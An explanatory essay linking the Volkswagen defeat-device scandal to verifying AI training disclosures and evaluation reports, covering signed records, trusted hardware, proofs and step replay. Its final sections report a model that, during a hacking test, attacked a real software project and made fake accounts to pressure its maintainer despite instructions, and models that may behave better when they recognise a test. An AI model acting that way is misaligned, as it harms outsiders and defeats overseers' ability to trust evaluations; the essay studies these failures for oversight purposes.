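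Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three vehicles with a portable instrument that sampled each vehicle's exhaust on the road. The five routes in California were a motorway, a mountain road and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst performers as Volkswagens.

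| Vehicle | Road emissions of nitrogen oxides, compared with the US limit | Official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 15 to 35 times the limit | Passed, at about half the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | 5 to 20 times the limit | Passed, at about 37% of the limit |
| C (another maker) | At or below the limit, except about 10 times in the hills | Not included |

Vehicle B also travelled nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. On flat stretches at a steady speed, they stayed below the limit.

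The laboratory results, from a California regulator's test centre, made faulty emission controls an unlikely explanation. The researchers had also checked all three vehicles for fault codes and driven them with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones.

The study did not show why the Volkswagens emitted so much. A high reading on the road doesn't prove cheating, since steep hills strain any engine. Thompson and colleagues also warned against drawing conclusions about other vehicles from a sample of three.

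### The notice of violation

Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. US regulators continued testing and refused to approve its 2016 diesel models until the company gave an adequate explanation. In September 2015, sixteen months after the study, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant only for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

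The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued Volkswagen a notice of violation on 18 September 2015, covering about 482,000 cars sold since 2008. The cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A second notice in November covered some larger engines. Volkswagen then told officials that the problem extended to all its 3.0-litre diesels, according to EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015).

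Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million vehicles worldwide. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Fines and compensation have cost it more than €32 billion, mostly in the United States, according to *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a July 2026 report in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

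The EPA also told carmakers it was adding tests to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. German authorities made small changes to the European laboratory test, such as starting with a hot engine, and found that every manufacturer they examined had cars that exceeded the limit.

### Europe moves the test onto the road

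The EU began on-road monitoring in April 2016 and made an on-road test compulsory for new types of car from September 2017. A portable instrument measures the exhaust during a drive of 90 to 120 minutes, split about equally between town, country and motorway. Traffic and weather make each trip different, so software can't recognise the test from a fixed driving pattern, but results for the same car can also vary between trips.

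Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, and manufacturers wanted time to redesign their cars. The EU therefore let cars exceed the laboratory limit on the road by a margin, which it later reduced.

| New types of diesel car from | Multiple of the laboratory limit | Nitrogen oxides allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
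| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the margin in court because it weakened a limit that the law had already set. They won in 2018, but the EU's highest court overturned that decision in January 2022, as newmobility.news' *EU Court of Justice dismisses ruling on Euro 6 diesel* (2022) reports. The court held that the cities had no right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether the margin was justified.

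Even with the margin, the change was large. A Euro 5 diesel that emitted four times its limit on the road produced 720 mg/km. A car that only just met the first on-road limit would emit 77% less, and one that only just met the 2023 limit would emit 88% less. These figures are calculated for the official trip, not measured in everyday driving. Roadside measurements of passing traffic have generally shown much lower emissions from diesels approved under the new rules, though millions of older cars are still in use.

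The EU also changed who could check cars. Since September 2020 each member state has had to test one vehicle already on its market for every 40,000 new registrations. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Before this, a manufacturer mostly answered to the authority that had approved the car, and it could choose which country's authority to ask for approval. Browsers created a similar weakness by trusting every certificate issuer equally.

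Since May 2016, manufacturers have had to describe a car's normal emission controls and any conditions in which the car departs from them. Since July 2017, they have also had to declare that the car contains no illegal defeat device. The declaration makes it harder for a company to claim later that it misunderstood the rules, though the company can still lie. Under Euro 7, the next standard, manufacturers need not disclose a departure from the normal controls if it never pushes emissions over the limit.

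The on-road test still covers only certain ranges of temperature, speed and road mix, so a car can meet the limit within those ranges but pollute more outside them, such as on a very cold morning.

### Cheating or ordinary engineering?

After the scandal, the UK government tested other manufacturers' cars and found no software like Volkswagen's, but many of the cars still far exceeded the laboratory limits on the road. The manufacturers said they reduced exhaust recirculation in cold weather to prevent soot deposits. A car with such a "thermal window" can pass the test without recognising it, as long as its emissions controls work best at the temperatures the test uses.

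In July 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that a system with a thermal window was a defeat device if it kept emissions within the limits only between 15 and 33°C and at altitudes below 1,000 metres. Preventing an immediate danger could justify such a system, but not if the system operated for most of the year in normal conditions. Volkswagen replied that its own thermal window began at 10°C and was legal, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

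Volkswagen's software update, which was supposed to remove the original cheat, introduced a thermal window. According to Cockerill's summary of a later EU ruling, the updated cars cut exhaust recirculation by 15% between −9 and 11°C and switched it off below −9°C. The court held that even the 15% cut made the update a defeat device. Authorities had approved the update, so approval was again poor evidence of how the cars behaved in normal use.

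In August 2025 the same court ruled that official approval does not excuse a manufacturer from liability. National courts may cap compensation at 15% of the purchase price, provided this is adequate for the buyer's loss (Court of Justice of the European Union, *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability*, 2025). The cap on a €30,000 car would be €4,500.

English law has since taken a narrower approach. Some 1.6 million owners sued various manufacturers, and in July 2026 the High Court ruled on about 40 alleged defeat devices, using 20 sample cars. The owners' lawyers argued that emission controls must work on the road much as they do in the test, even at −15°C. Cockerill, the judge, thought this would make nearly every diesel of the period illegal. Some manufacturers argued that the ban covered only true cheat devices, while others wanted wide freedom to trade one pollutant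 against another. She thought that such freedom would come close to letting manufacturers do anything as long as the car passed the test.

The judge decided that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emissions controls work better during it, so worse performance on the road was not enough. According to the High Court's summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), most of the allegations failed, but the court found against one device in Mercedes cars and another in some Peugeot-Citroën cars. Under a broader definition, it would have found defeat devices in cars from every manufacturer it examined.

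The owners' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), say the ruling makes British law differ from the law in much of Europe. In October the judge refused the owners permission to appeal, so they must ask the Court of Appeal directly (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Mercedes has argued that it owes its customers nothing because they lost nothing (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

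I think the English definition describes cheating better but is a poor basis for controlling pollution, because people breathe the same exhaust whether the engineers meant to fool a test or protect a valve. An on-road limit largely avoids this problem, because a regulator can reject a car for what it emits without proving why. Both sides in the English case agreed that the limits for these older cars applied only in the laboratory, so the court had to spend months on the purpose of the software.

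### Why outsiders could catch it

The West Virginia researchers didn't need Volkswagen's cooperation, because they could get ordinary cars, drive them as customers would and measure the exhaust themselves. They also had a legal limit to compare the results with. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, describes the same university laboratory's later tests of five Fiat Chrysler diesels on rollers and on the road. In 2022 Fiat Chrysler's US business pleaded guilty to conspiring to deceive regulators and customers about the emissions of this type of vehicle.

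Independent measurement was much less useful for finding the cause. Volkswagen confessed only after regulators threatened its sales. In the English case, experts had to restore old versions of the engine software, and their reports totalled more than 10,000 pages.

The method also depends on the manufacturer not knowing which cars outsiders are testing. If Volkswagen had identified the researchers' cars and sent them different software, those cars could have passed the road tests as well.

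## Claims about how an AI model was trained

The West Virginia researchers could test Volkswagen's claims by driving its cars. Claims about how a developer trained an AI model are harder to test, because they concern past events inside the developer's data centres, and the finished model contains little evidence of them.

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training usually starts with random numbers and adjusts them slightly after each batch of data, over many thousands of steps. A *training disclosure* is a developer's statement about the data, methods or computing power used to make a model.

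### Who relies on training disclosures

A novelist may want to know whether a developer copied her books. A researcher comparing two models needs to know that neither trained on the test questions. Some governments treat the amount of computing power used in training as a rough sign of how dangerous a model might be, which gives developers a reason to understate how much they used. A hospital that pays a cloud company to adapt a model has to trust that the company did all the work it charged for.

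Questioning a finished model seldom settles claims about how it was trained. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that a model can memorise a passage without ever reproducing it on request. Models also sometimes complete a passage word for word although it was not in their training data, by piecing together fragments of similar text. Other facts leave no trace in the model, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or what the workers who labelled it earned.

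### California's law and the EU's template

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites, covering twelve topics. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that these include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them and whether it paid for them. Developers must also state whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they used synthetic (computer-generated) data. The law covers systems released since 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies.

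Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its chatbot, Grok, on one of her drawings. A summary of the training data might name a dataset and say when the company collected it. The law doesn't require a searchable list of works, so she still wouldn't know whether her drawing was used.

The summaries published so far are mostly vague. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI's summary listed broad categories such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, in which it said its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail, but not enough for anyone to check whether a particular book or person was in the data.

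AB 2013 doesn't assign any agency to check the answers. The state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the state's Justice Department has requested money for that work. If a court counted each missing summary as one violation, ignoring the law could cost less than paying a lawyer to write the summary.

xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argues that California is forcing it to speak and to give up trade secrets, which it called "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. That ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become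 the Regulator* (2026) notes. A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under a template the European Commission published in July 2025, developers describe the model and its data in general terms, list their main sources and explain how they processed the data. For material collected from the web, they name the largest sites, normally the top 10% by amount of content, but not individual pages or works.

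The EU's duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines was due to begin a year later. The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which gives European developers a much stronger incentive to publish something. They have less reason to fear a close check of its accuracy because, according to the Act's preamble, the EU's AI Office should monitor whether developers have met their duties without assessing the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

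### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues argue that such laws rest on three mistakes, one of which is assuming that the required information answers people's questions. They compare common questions with the least disclosure that could answer each one, and the table gives examples.

| Question | Disclosure needed | Required by AB 2013? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the data include personal information? | General description | Yes |
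| Did the data include my book? | An answer about that particular book | No |
| Were these test questions in the data? | An answer about those particular questions | No |
| Do the data represent the whole population? | A large random sample, or all the data | No |
| Did the people who labelled the data get fair pay? | Description of their work and pay | No |

These laws also don't guarantee that companies will answer accurately. Supporters often compare the laws to nutrition labels, but in 1994 US food inspectors found that 48% of the products they sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. The responsible agencies nevertheless abandoned random checks. Inspectors can at least measure vitamins in a laboratory, but no laboratory test of a finished model can show whether people consented to the use of their data.

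Accurate answers can also cost the developer money. A company that admits using copyrighted books makes it easier for the authors to sue, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case over pirated books. A $2,500 penalty for a vague summary is far smaller.

Finally, the laws assume that disclosure changes behaviour. If every capable model trains on most of the public internet, a customer who objects has no better product to choose. Companies may also disclose too much. After the US required allergy labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, since over-reporting carried little risk. Similarly, a statement that training data "may include" copyrighted material is true of almost every large model, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

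Defenders of AB 2013 make a more modest case for it. California told the appeals court that summaries help people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports the state in the case, objects in *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* to letting AI companies decide what the public may know about their products. Neither argument answers the point about enforcement. But a summary that nobody checks at the time can still be useful if it is definite enough that a former employee or a court may later be able to contradict it.

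xAI complains that the law reveals too much, and Shen and colleagues that it reveals too little. Both could be right. A list of sources might help a rival that is choosing what data to collect, and still be useless to the illustrator. A better arrangement would let outsiders check a specific claim without seeing everything else, and several technical methods aim to do that.

### Signed records

A developer can tie its training disclosure to a particular model file. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a scheme in which software hashes the training data, the code and the finished model, then signs a single record containing these hashes and details of the settings and hardware. Anyone who downloads the model can hash the file and check whether the result matches the record.

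An organisation can then check the record automatically before it uses the model. For example, the software would hold an unsigned model for review if its file format could run hidden code, and would block it if a trial run showed it contacting unknown computers. Tan and colleagues have not yet published tests of the idea.

The record is reliable only if its signer is honest. A developer could hash a clean dataset, train on a different one and sign a record naming the clean one, and every check would pass. Citadelle's letters to EY had the same weakness.

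A signed record stops a developer from changing its account of how it trained a model. If the developer publishes the record's hash in an append-only log on the day it releases the model, it can't substitute a more convenient dataset when someone sues two years later.

### Trusted hardware

An *attestation* is a signed statement, produced by hardware or software, of which program ran on which data. Some chips can produce one using a secret key that the manufacturer puts inside them. The chip hashes the program and data it loads, then signs the result with the key. A developer who trained on a different dataset would get an attestation with a different hash.

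Outsiders then need to trust the chip more than the developer, but the developer usually has the chip in its building. Anyone who extracts the chip's key can sign false attestations. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites recent research showing that AI programs on trusted hardware can still be vulnerable to attack through the chip's internal workings or its host computer.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger design, in which a second processor beside each AI chip would monitor everything going in and out. Both would sit inside a sealed case that erases the keys if anyone tries to open it. The processors could combine their reports, which would let a developer prove that a training run used less than a certain amount of computing power without revealing the exact figure or anything about its methods.

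Nobody had built such a device when they wrote, and they expected early versions to compromise on security. Even the simpler protection in AI chips then on sale did not cover jobs that run across several chips, as large training runs do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests substituting physical inspections of data centres until the technology matures. Inspections can start sooner, but a developer must be willing to let inspectors in.

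### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. The friend holds the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again, and Ann says whether he swapped them. They repeat this twenty times. If the balls were the same colour, Ann could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be less than one in a million. If she is right every time, the friend is convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

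A developer could use the same principle for a training run. It would publish hashes of its data and its finished model, then a mathematical proof that running the declared training program on that data produces that model. Outsiders could check the proof without seeing the data or weights or having to trust a chip.

The difficulty is that the proof takes a long time to produce. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that one system needs a little under a second to prove each training step of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a model with 2 billion parameters would need about 200 seconds per step. Proving 100,000 steps would then take around 230 days, and leading models are far larger.

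Su and colleagues consider these proofs currently too resource-intensive for routine training of large models, though better methods may reduce the resources needed. In June 2026, Pierre Peigné, Ky Nguyen and Paul Wang argued that such proofs are possible even for the most advanced models with purpose-built hardware.

### Replaying a sample of steps

Repeating a few training steps to see whether they give the same result takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. The developer first commits to a record of the whole run, for example by publishing hashes of the model at regular intervals. A random draw then decides which steps to repeat. The draw comes after the commitment because a developer who knew it in advance could cheat on all the other steps.

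If each step has a probability $p$ of being replayed, and a replay always exposes a false step, the chance that $k$ false steps all escape is

$$(1-p)^k$$

| False steps | Chance that all escape if 1% of steps are replayed | If 5% are replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 0.7% | about 1 in 140 billion |

Replaying 1% of a training run's steps is a good way to catch a developer who cheated throughout the run, but it would probably miss one who cheated briefly. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten false steps, a checker would have to replay about 26% of the run.

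The developer must also have only one try, so a sensible checker treats an abandoned run as a failed one. A developer that falsified 500 steps would need about 150 complete runs, on average, to get one that escaped detection, which is far too expensive. With ten false steps, nine runs in ten would escape detection.

A replay of a training run rarely matches the original exactly, even when the developer is honest. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the answer. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from the left typically gives 0.6000000000000001, and adding them from the right gives 0.6. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the tiny differences build up over thousands of steps. The checker has to allow for these differences without allowing small acts of cheating. An early family of schemes, called proof-of-learning, turned out to be unreliable.

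Su and colleagues first run the same honest training on different chips to measure how much the results vary without cheating. They compare gradients, the adjustments that each batch of data calls for, because cheating shows up more clearly there than in the weights. Their system, OVIG, detected every attack they tried, including skipped data and low-precision shortcuts. It wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time when the training set-up stayed fixed, and increased the amount of computing by 14.3%.

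OVIG is designed for customers who hire someone else to adapt a model. A committee repeats a sample of the work, and the system assumes that most committee members are honest. The committee also needs the training data, which a hospital or a secretive developer may not want to hand over.

### How Training Witnesses works

In Liu and Sharma's method, software on the developer's own computers does the replay and records the result in a form outsiders can check. Outsiders don't need the training data or a powerful machine; in their tests, a single core of an ordinary processor was enough to check the records.

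The software writes a record of every training step. Each record contains hashes, or short fingerprints, of the model before and after the step, of the batch of data, and of the optimiser state, which is mostly running averages that guide later adjustments. It also contains a hash of the previous record. If someone alters the record of step 300, its hash no longer matches the one stored at step 301, and they would have to rewrite every later record to hide the change. The software signs each record with a new key made from the last one, so a thief who copied the key at step 300 could forge later records but not earlier ones.

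Once the fingerprints for a step are fixed, the software uses them and a secret to decide whether to replay the step. By then, the developer has committed to the result. To replay the step, the software restores the earlier state, runs the declared training program on the declared data and compares the outcomes.

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the software takes a "sketch" of them first. It combines the weights into a smaller set of sums and hashes those. A simplified version with four weights and two sums shows why this works:

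$$S_1 = a + b + c + d \qquad S_2 = a + 2b + 3c + 4d$$

| Weights | First sum | Second sum | Noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 7, 4 (original) | 18 | 46 | |
| 5, 3, 7, 4 (one changed) | 19 | 48 | Yes |
| 6, 1, 7, 4 (two changed) | 18 | 45 | Yes |
| 6, 0, 8, 4 (three changed) | 18 | 46 | No |

Changing only one or two of these weights always changes at least one of the two sums. With 100 sums for each row of 1,000 weights, a cheat would have to alter at least 101 weights in that row to keep every sum the same. The real system chooses the combinations at random. Anyone who has the finished model can repeat the sums and look for the result in the records, and a match links the model to that particular run.

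The data fingerprints let outsiders check whether a given passage was in the training data. The software fingerprints every overlapping stretch of text of a fixed length, so a researcher can fingerprint a test question and search for it. The search finds only exact copies, a limit that Shen and colleagues attribute to such methods generally. A developer could therefore train on a paraphrase or translation of the question without producing a match.

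### Tests, cost and trust

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. They secretly swapped, added or removed training data and replayed 1% of the training steps. The system almost always detected changes that were large enough, based on earlier research, to corrupt a model, and the detection rates closely matched the theory. An older statistical method often missed added data.

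Training the 2-billion-parameter model took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. At that rate, a 30-day run would take up to 36 days. This overhead is small compared with that of a zero-knowledge proof, but a company racing a rival might still object to the extra six days. The test used two chips, whereas developers train leading models on many thousands, and nobody has shown that the figures hold at that scale.

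The researchers spread the false data evenly over the training run. A developer who put the same data into just ten steps would have a 90% chance of evading a check that replays 1% of the steps, although the model might learn less from data concentrated in this way.

The formal guarantee is also weaker than the sampling table suggests. Training on undeclared text normally changes the optimiser state, which a replay compares in full. But a developer might edit the weights directly, in a pattern that leaves the sketch unchanged. The replay would then detect the edit only if it had changed the one weight chosen at random for comparison. If each edit touched 1% of the weights, a developer could make such edits in 500 steps and escape detection about 95% of the time. Liu and Sharma tried to build such an attack against a 100-million-parameter model, and the sketch detected every attempt they report.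 This is encouraging, but a more skilled attacker might succeed.

The system's biggest assumption is that the developer can't alter the software that signs the records or extract its keys, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. The keys are hidden in deliberately confusing code. Liu and Sharma gave an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to forge a record, and it failed. They acknowledge that this was not a professional security audit. Stronger AI models exist, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake would not give up after eight hours. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the confusing code, but would bring back much of the overhead the system is meant to avoid.

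The current version works only if the developer releases at least the finished weights. Many of the most capable models are available only through their developers' websites and apps, so outsiders couldn't use it to check those models.

### Other runs and mislabelled data

A valid training record shows that a particular run used particular data. It doesn't show that the developer did no other training.

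A developer could secretly train a model on the test questions, then use it as the starting point for a recorded run on clean data. Liu and Sharma's system gives the checker the starting weights, but secret training is very hard to spot in a list of billions of numbers. The checker would need to know that the weights were random or came from a trusted public model. A developer could also do twenty honest runs and publish only the best, which would make its method look more reliable than it is.

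Synthetic data can also make an accurate training record misleading. Suppose a developer trains one model on pirated novels, uses it to generate millions of new stories, and trains a second model on those. The second model's record would correctly list all its data as synthetic, much as the medieval Chancery correctly recorded that a king had confirmed a forged charter.

Outsiders can limit hidden training runs by accounting for the developer's chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and lets a checker verify the entries, partly by repeating some of the work. A centre that runs 10,000 chips for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If the checker can account for 7 million, at most 200,000 remain for secret training. The centre therefore couldn't have hidden a run as large as a declared one that took 2 million chip-hours, but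 it could still have trained an existing model on a few thousand test answers. The scheme also misses any chips the checker doesn't know about.

A record also does not show that the data were lawful or matched their description. A pirated copy of a novel can have the same hash as a licensed one. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a trusted computer can prove which website a weather report came from, but not that it rained.

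For some of these claims, source confirmation works better than cryptography. If a developer says it licensed a publisher's books, an outsider can ask the publisher. That won't work for text copied from millions of websites, whose owners mostly don't know that anyone took it. Scher and Thiergart also recommend conducting interviews and protecting whistleblowers, who might reveal a secret training run that isn't in any record.

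## AI evaluation reports

An *evaluation report* gives a model's results on tests of ability or safety. Developers publish one with most major models, and customers and regulators use the scores to compare models and decide whether they are safe enough to use.

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 97% of dangerous requests. Anyone who relies on that figure assumes that the developer tested the model it sells, that the model hadn't seen the questions during training, and that 97% was not the best of many attempts. They also assume that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and that refusing those requests is a good sign of how it will behave elsewhere. If any of these is false, the score can be accurate but misleading.

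A model's score also depends on how the test is run. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) gave one of Meta's small Llama models a multiple-choice exam called MMLU. It got 58.9% of the answers right, compared with a published figure of 66.7%. They attribute the gap to the prompt, because the published test first showed the model five worked examples and theirs did not. Both figures are correct, but comparing one model's score with examples to another's score without them would be a mistake.

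### A different model from the one released

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for its Maverick model, which put it second on the site. In its announcement, Meta attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned to appeal to people in conversation. The version people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when the site's operators tested it.

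The votes were real, and Meta had disclosed, though not prominently, that the model was customised. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they tightened their rules. They also published more than 2,000 of the contests so people could see which answers voters had preferred.

Outsiders could expose the difference because anyone could download Maverick. If a model is available only through its developer's website, outsiders can test whatever the site provides that day but can't tell whether it is the model in the report.

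### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on text from the web, which includes many published tests and their answers. A model that has memorised an answer will get that question right even if it could not have worked it out. If a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar questions and has memorised the answers to 20% of the test, it will score 68% (all of the memorised questions and 60% of the rest).

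In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, tested whether AI models had memorised problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. They wrote more than a thousand new problems of the same style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

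Leaked test questions seem to be a common problem. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of them in about half of the 31 models it examined. It also cites later work showing that leaked questions raise the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones. A leaked test could therefore exaggerate how much a developer gained by making its model bigger.

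None of this requires dishonesty. A developer may not know that a test was somewhere in the billions of pages it collected.

### The best of many attempts

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on the site while preparing to release Llama 4 and published the score of the best, as Trask and colleagues recount.

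Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if every test is fair. Suppose 27 variants all have a true rating of 1400, but each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The chance that at least one variant scores above 1410 is about 99%, and the highest score will be about 1420 on average.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess in the best score |
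|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 100 | 25 points |

The excess grows more slowly with each additional attempt, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. It is also proportional to the test's random error, so halving the error halves the excess.

In practice, variants differ in quality, so choosing the best is partly sensible engineering. If the true ratings also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer will appear about 28 points better than the average variant. About 14 of those points will reflect a real difference in quality, and the rest will be luck.

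On Chatbot Arena, the effect of luck was probably smaller than 20 points. A rating based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a random error of roughly 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 13 points too high by chance. A 13-point lead means winning only about 52% of contests, but it can move a model up several places when the top models are close together.

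Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's contest data, while 83 openly downloadable models together received about 30%. A developer with more data can learn more about what the site's voters like.

The operators disputed the study. They said any developer could test models before release, so it was not unfair if some chose to test more than others. They also saw no point in publishing scores for models that nobody could use. Votes cast after a model's release gradually correct a lucky start. If the first 3,000 votes eventually make up a quarter of the total, only about 3 of the 13 points will remain. But a developer gets most of its publicity in the first week, and a reader who doesn't know about the other 26 variants has no reason to discount the score.

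### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's software detected an emissions test by its fixed driving pattern. An AI model may similarly detect that a scenario looks artificial, and it sometimes writes this in its chain of thought, the working notes it produces before answering or acting.

Some of the best recent measurements followed an accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it could also reach the real internet. In nine of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts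 to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. AISI (2026) concluded that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access, using software that imitated real websites' responses. They restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four, the model usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. But even with all 16, it carried on attacking in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

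Five of the other six models in these replays also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. A safety test based only on a model's answers about what it should do could therefore give a high score to a model that does the opposite.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

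| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
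| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models both had perfect scores, but the reasons in their working notes differed. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might behave worse when an attack is easier.

Opus 5.5's score is hard to interpret for another reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't be confident that the newer models are better behaved, because they may only be better at recognising this kind of test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

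Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed real people were involved, in which case the 32% figure is too high. Evaluators can't rely on this explanation, though, because Mythos 5 also said its targets were simulated when it attacked a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues advise treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

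A model's notes don't show everything it recognises. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, but it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2% of runs. Anthropic has similarly cautioned that a model's silence about being tested is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of recognition. AISI named test recognition as an important limitation of its earlier results on whether models would sabotage research.

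### What a good safety score is worth

The value of a pass depends on how often an unsafe model would also pass. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time, while an unsafe one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and always passes if it does. Suppose also that the reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

| Chance that an unsafe model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence that a model that passed is safe |
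|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 4.4 | 81% |
| 45% | 56% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 90% | 92% | 1.03 | 51% |

The first two rows use Mythos 5's figures from before and after someone asked it about the test. The same pass is fairly good evidence in one row and weak evidence in the other, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell which row applies. Repeating the test with similar questions adds little evidence, as with the emissions tests.

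A safety score is much more useful if the report also states how often the model recognised that it was being tested, both unprompted and when asked. If the model didn't carry out an attack, the report should also explain whether it lacked the ability or declined.

### Secret questions, registered plans and outside reruns

Several remedies can make an evaluation report more reliable, but none of them covers every weakness.

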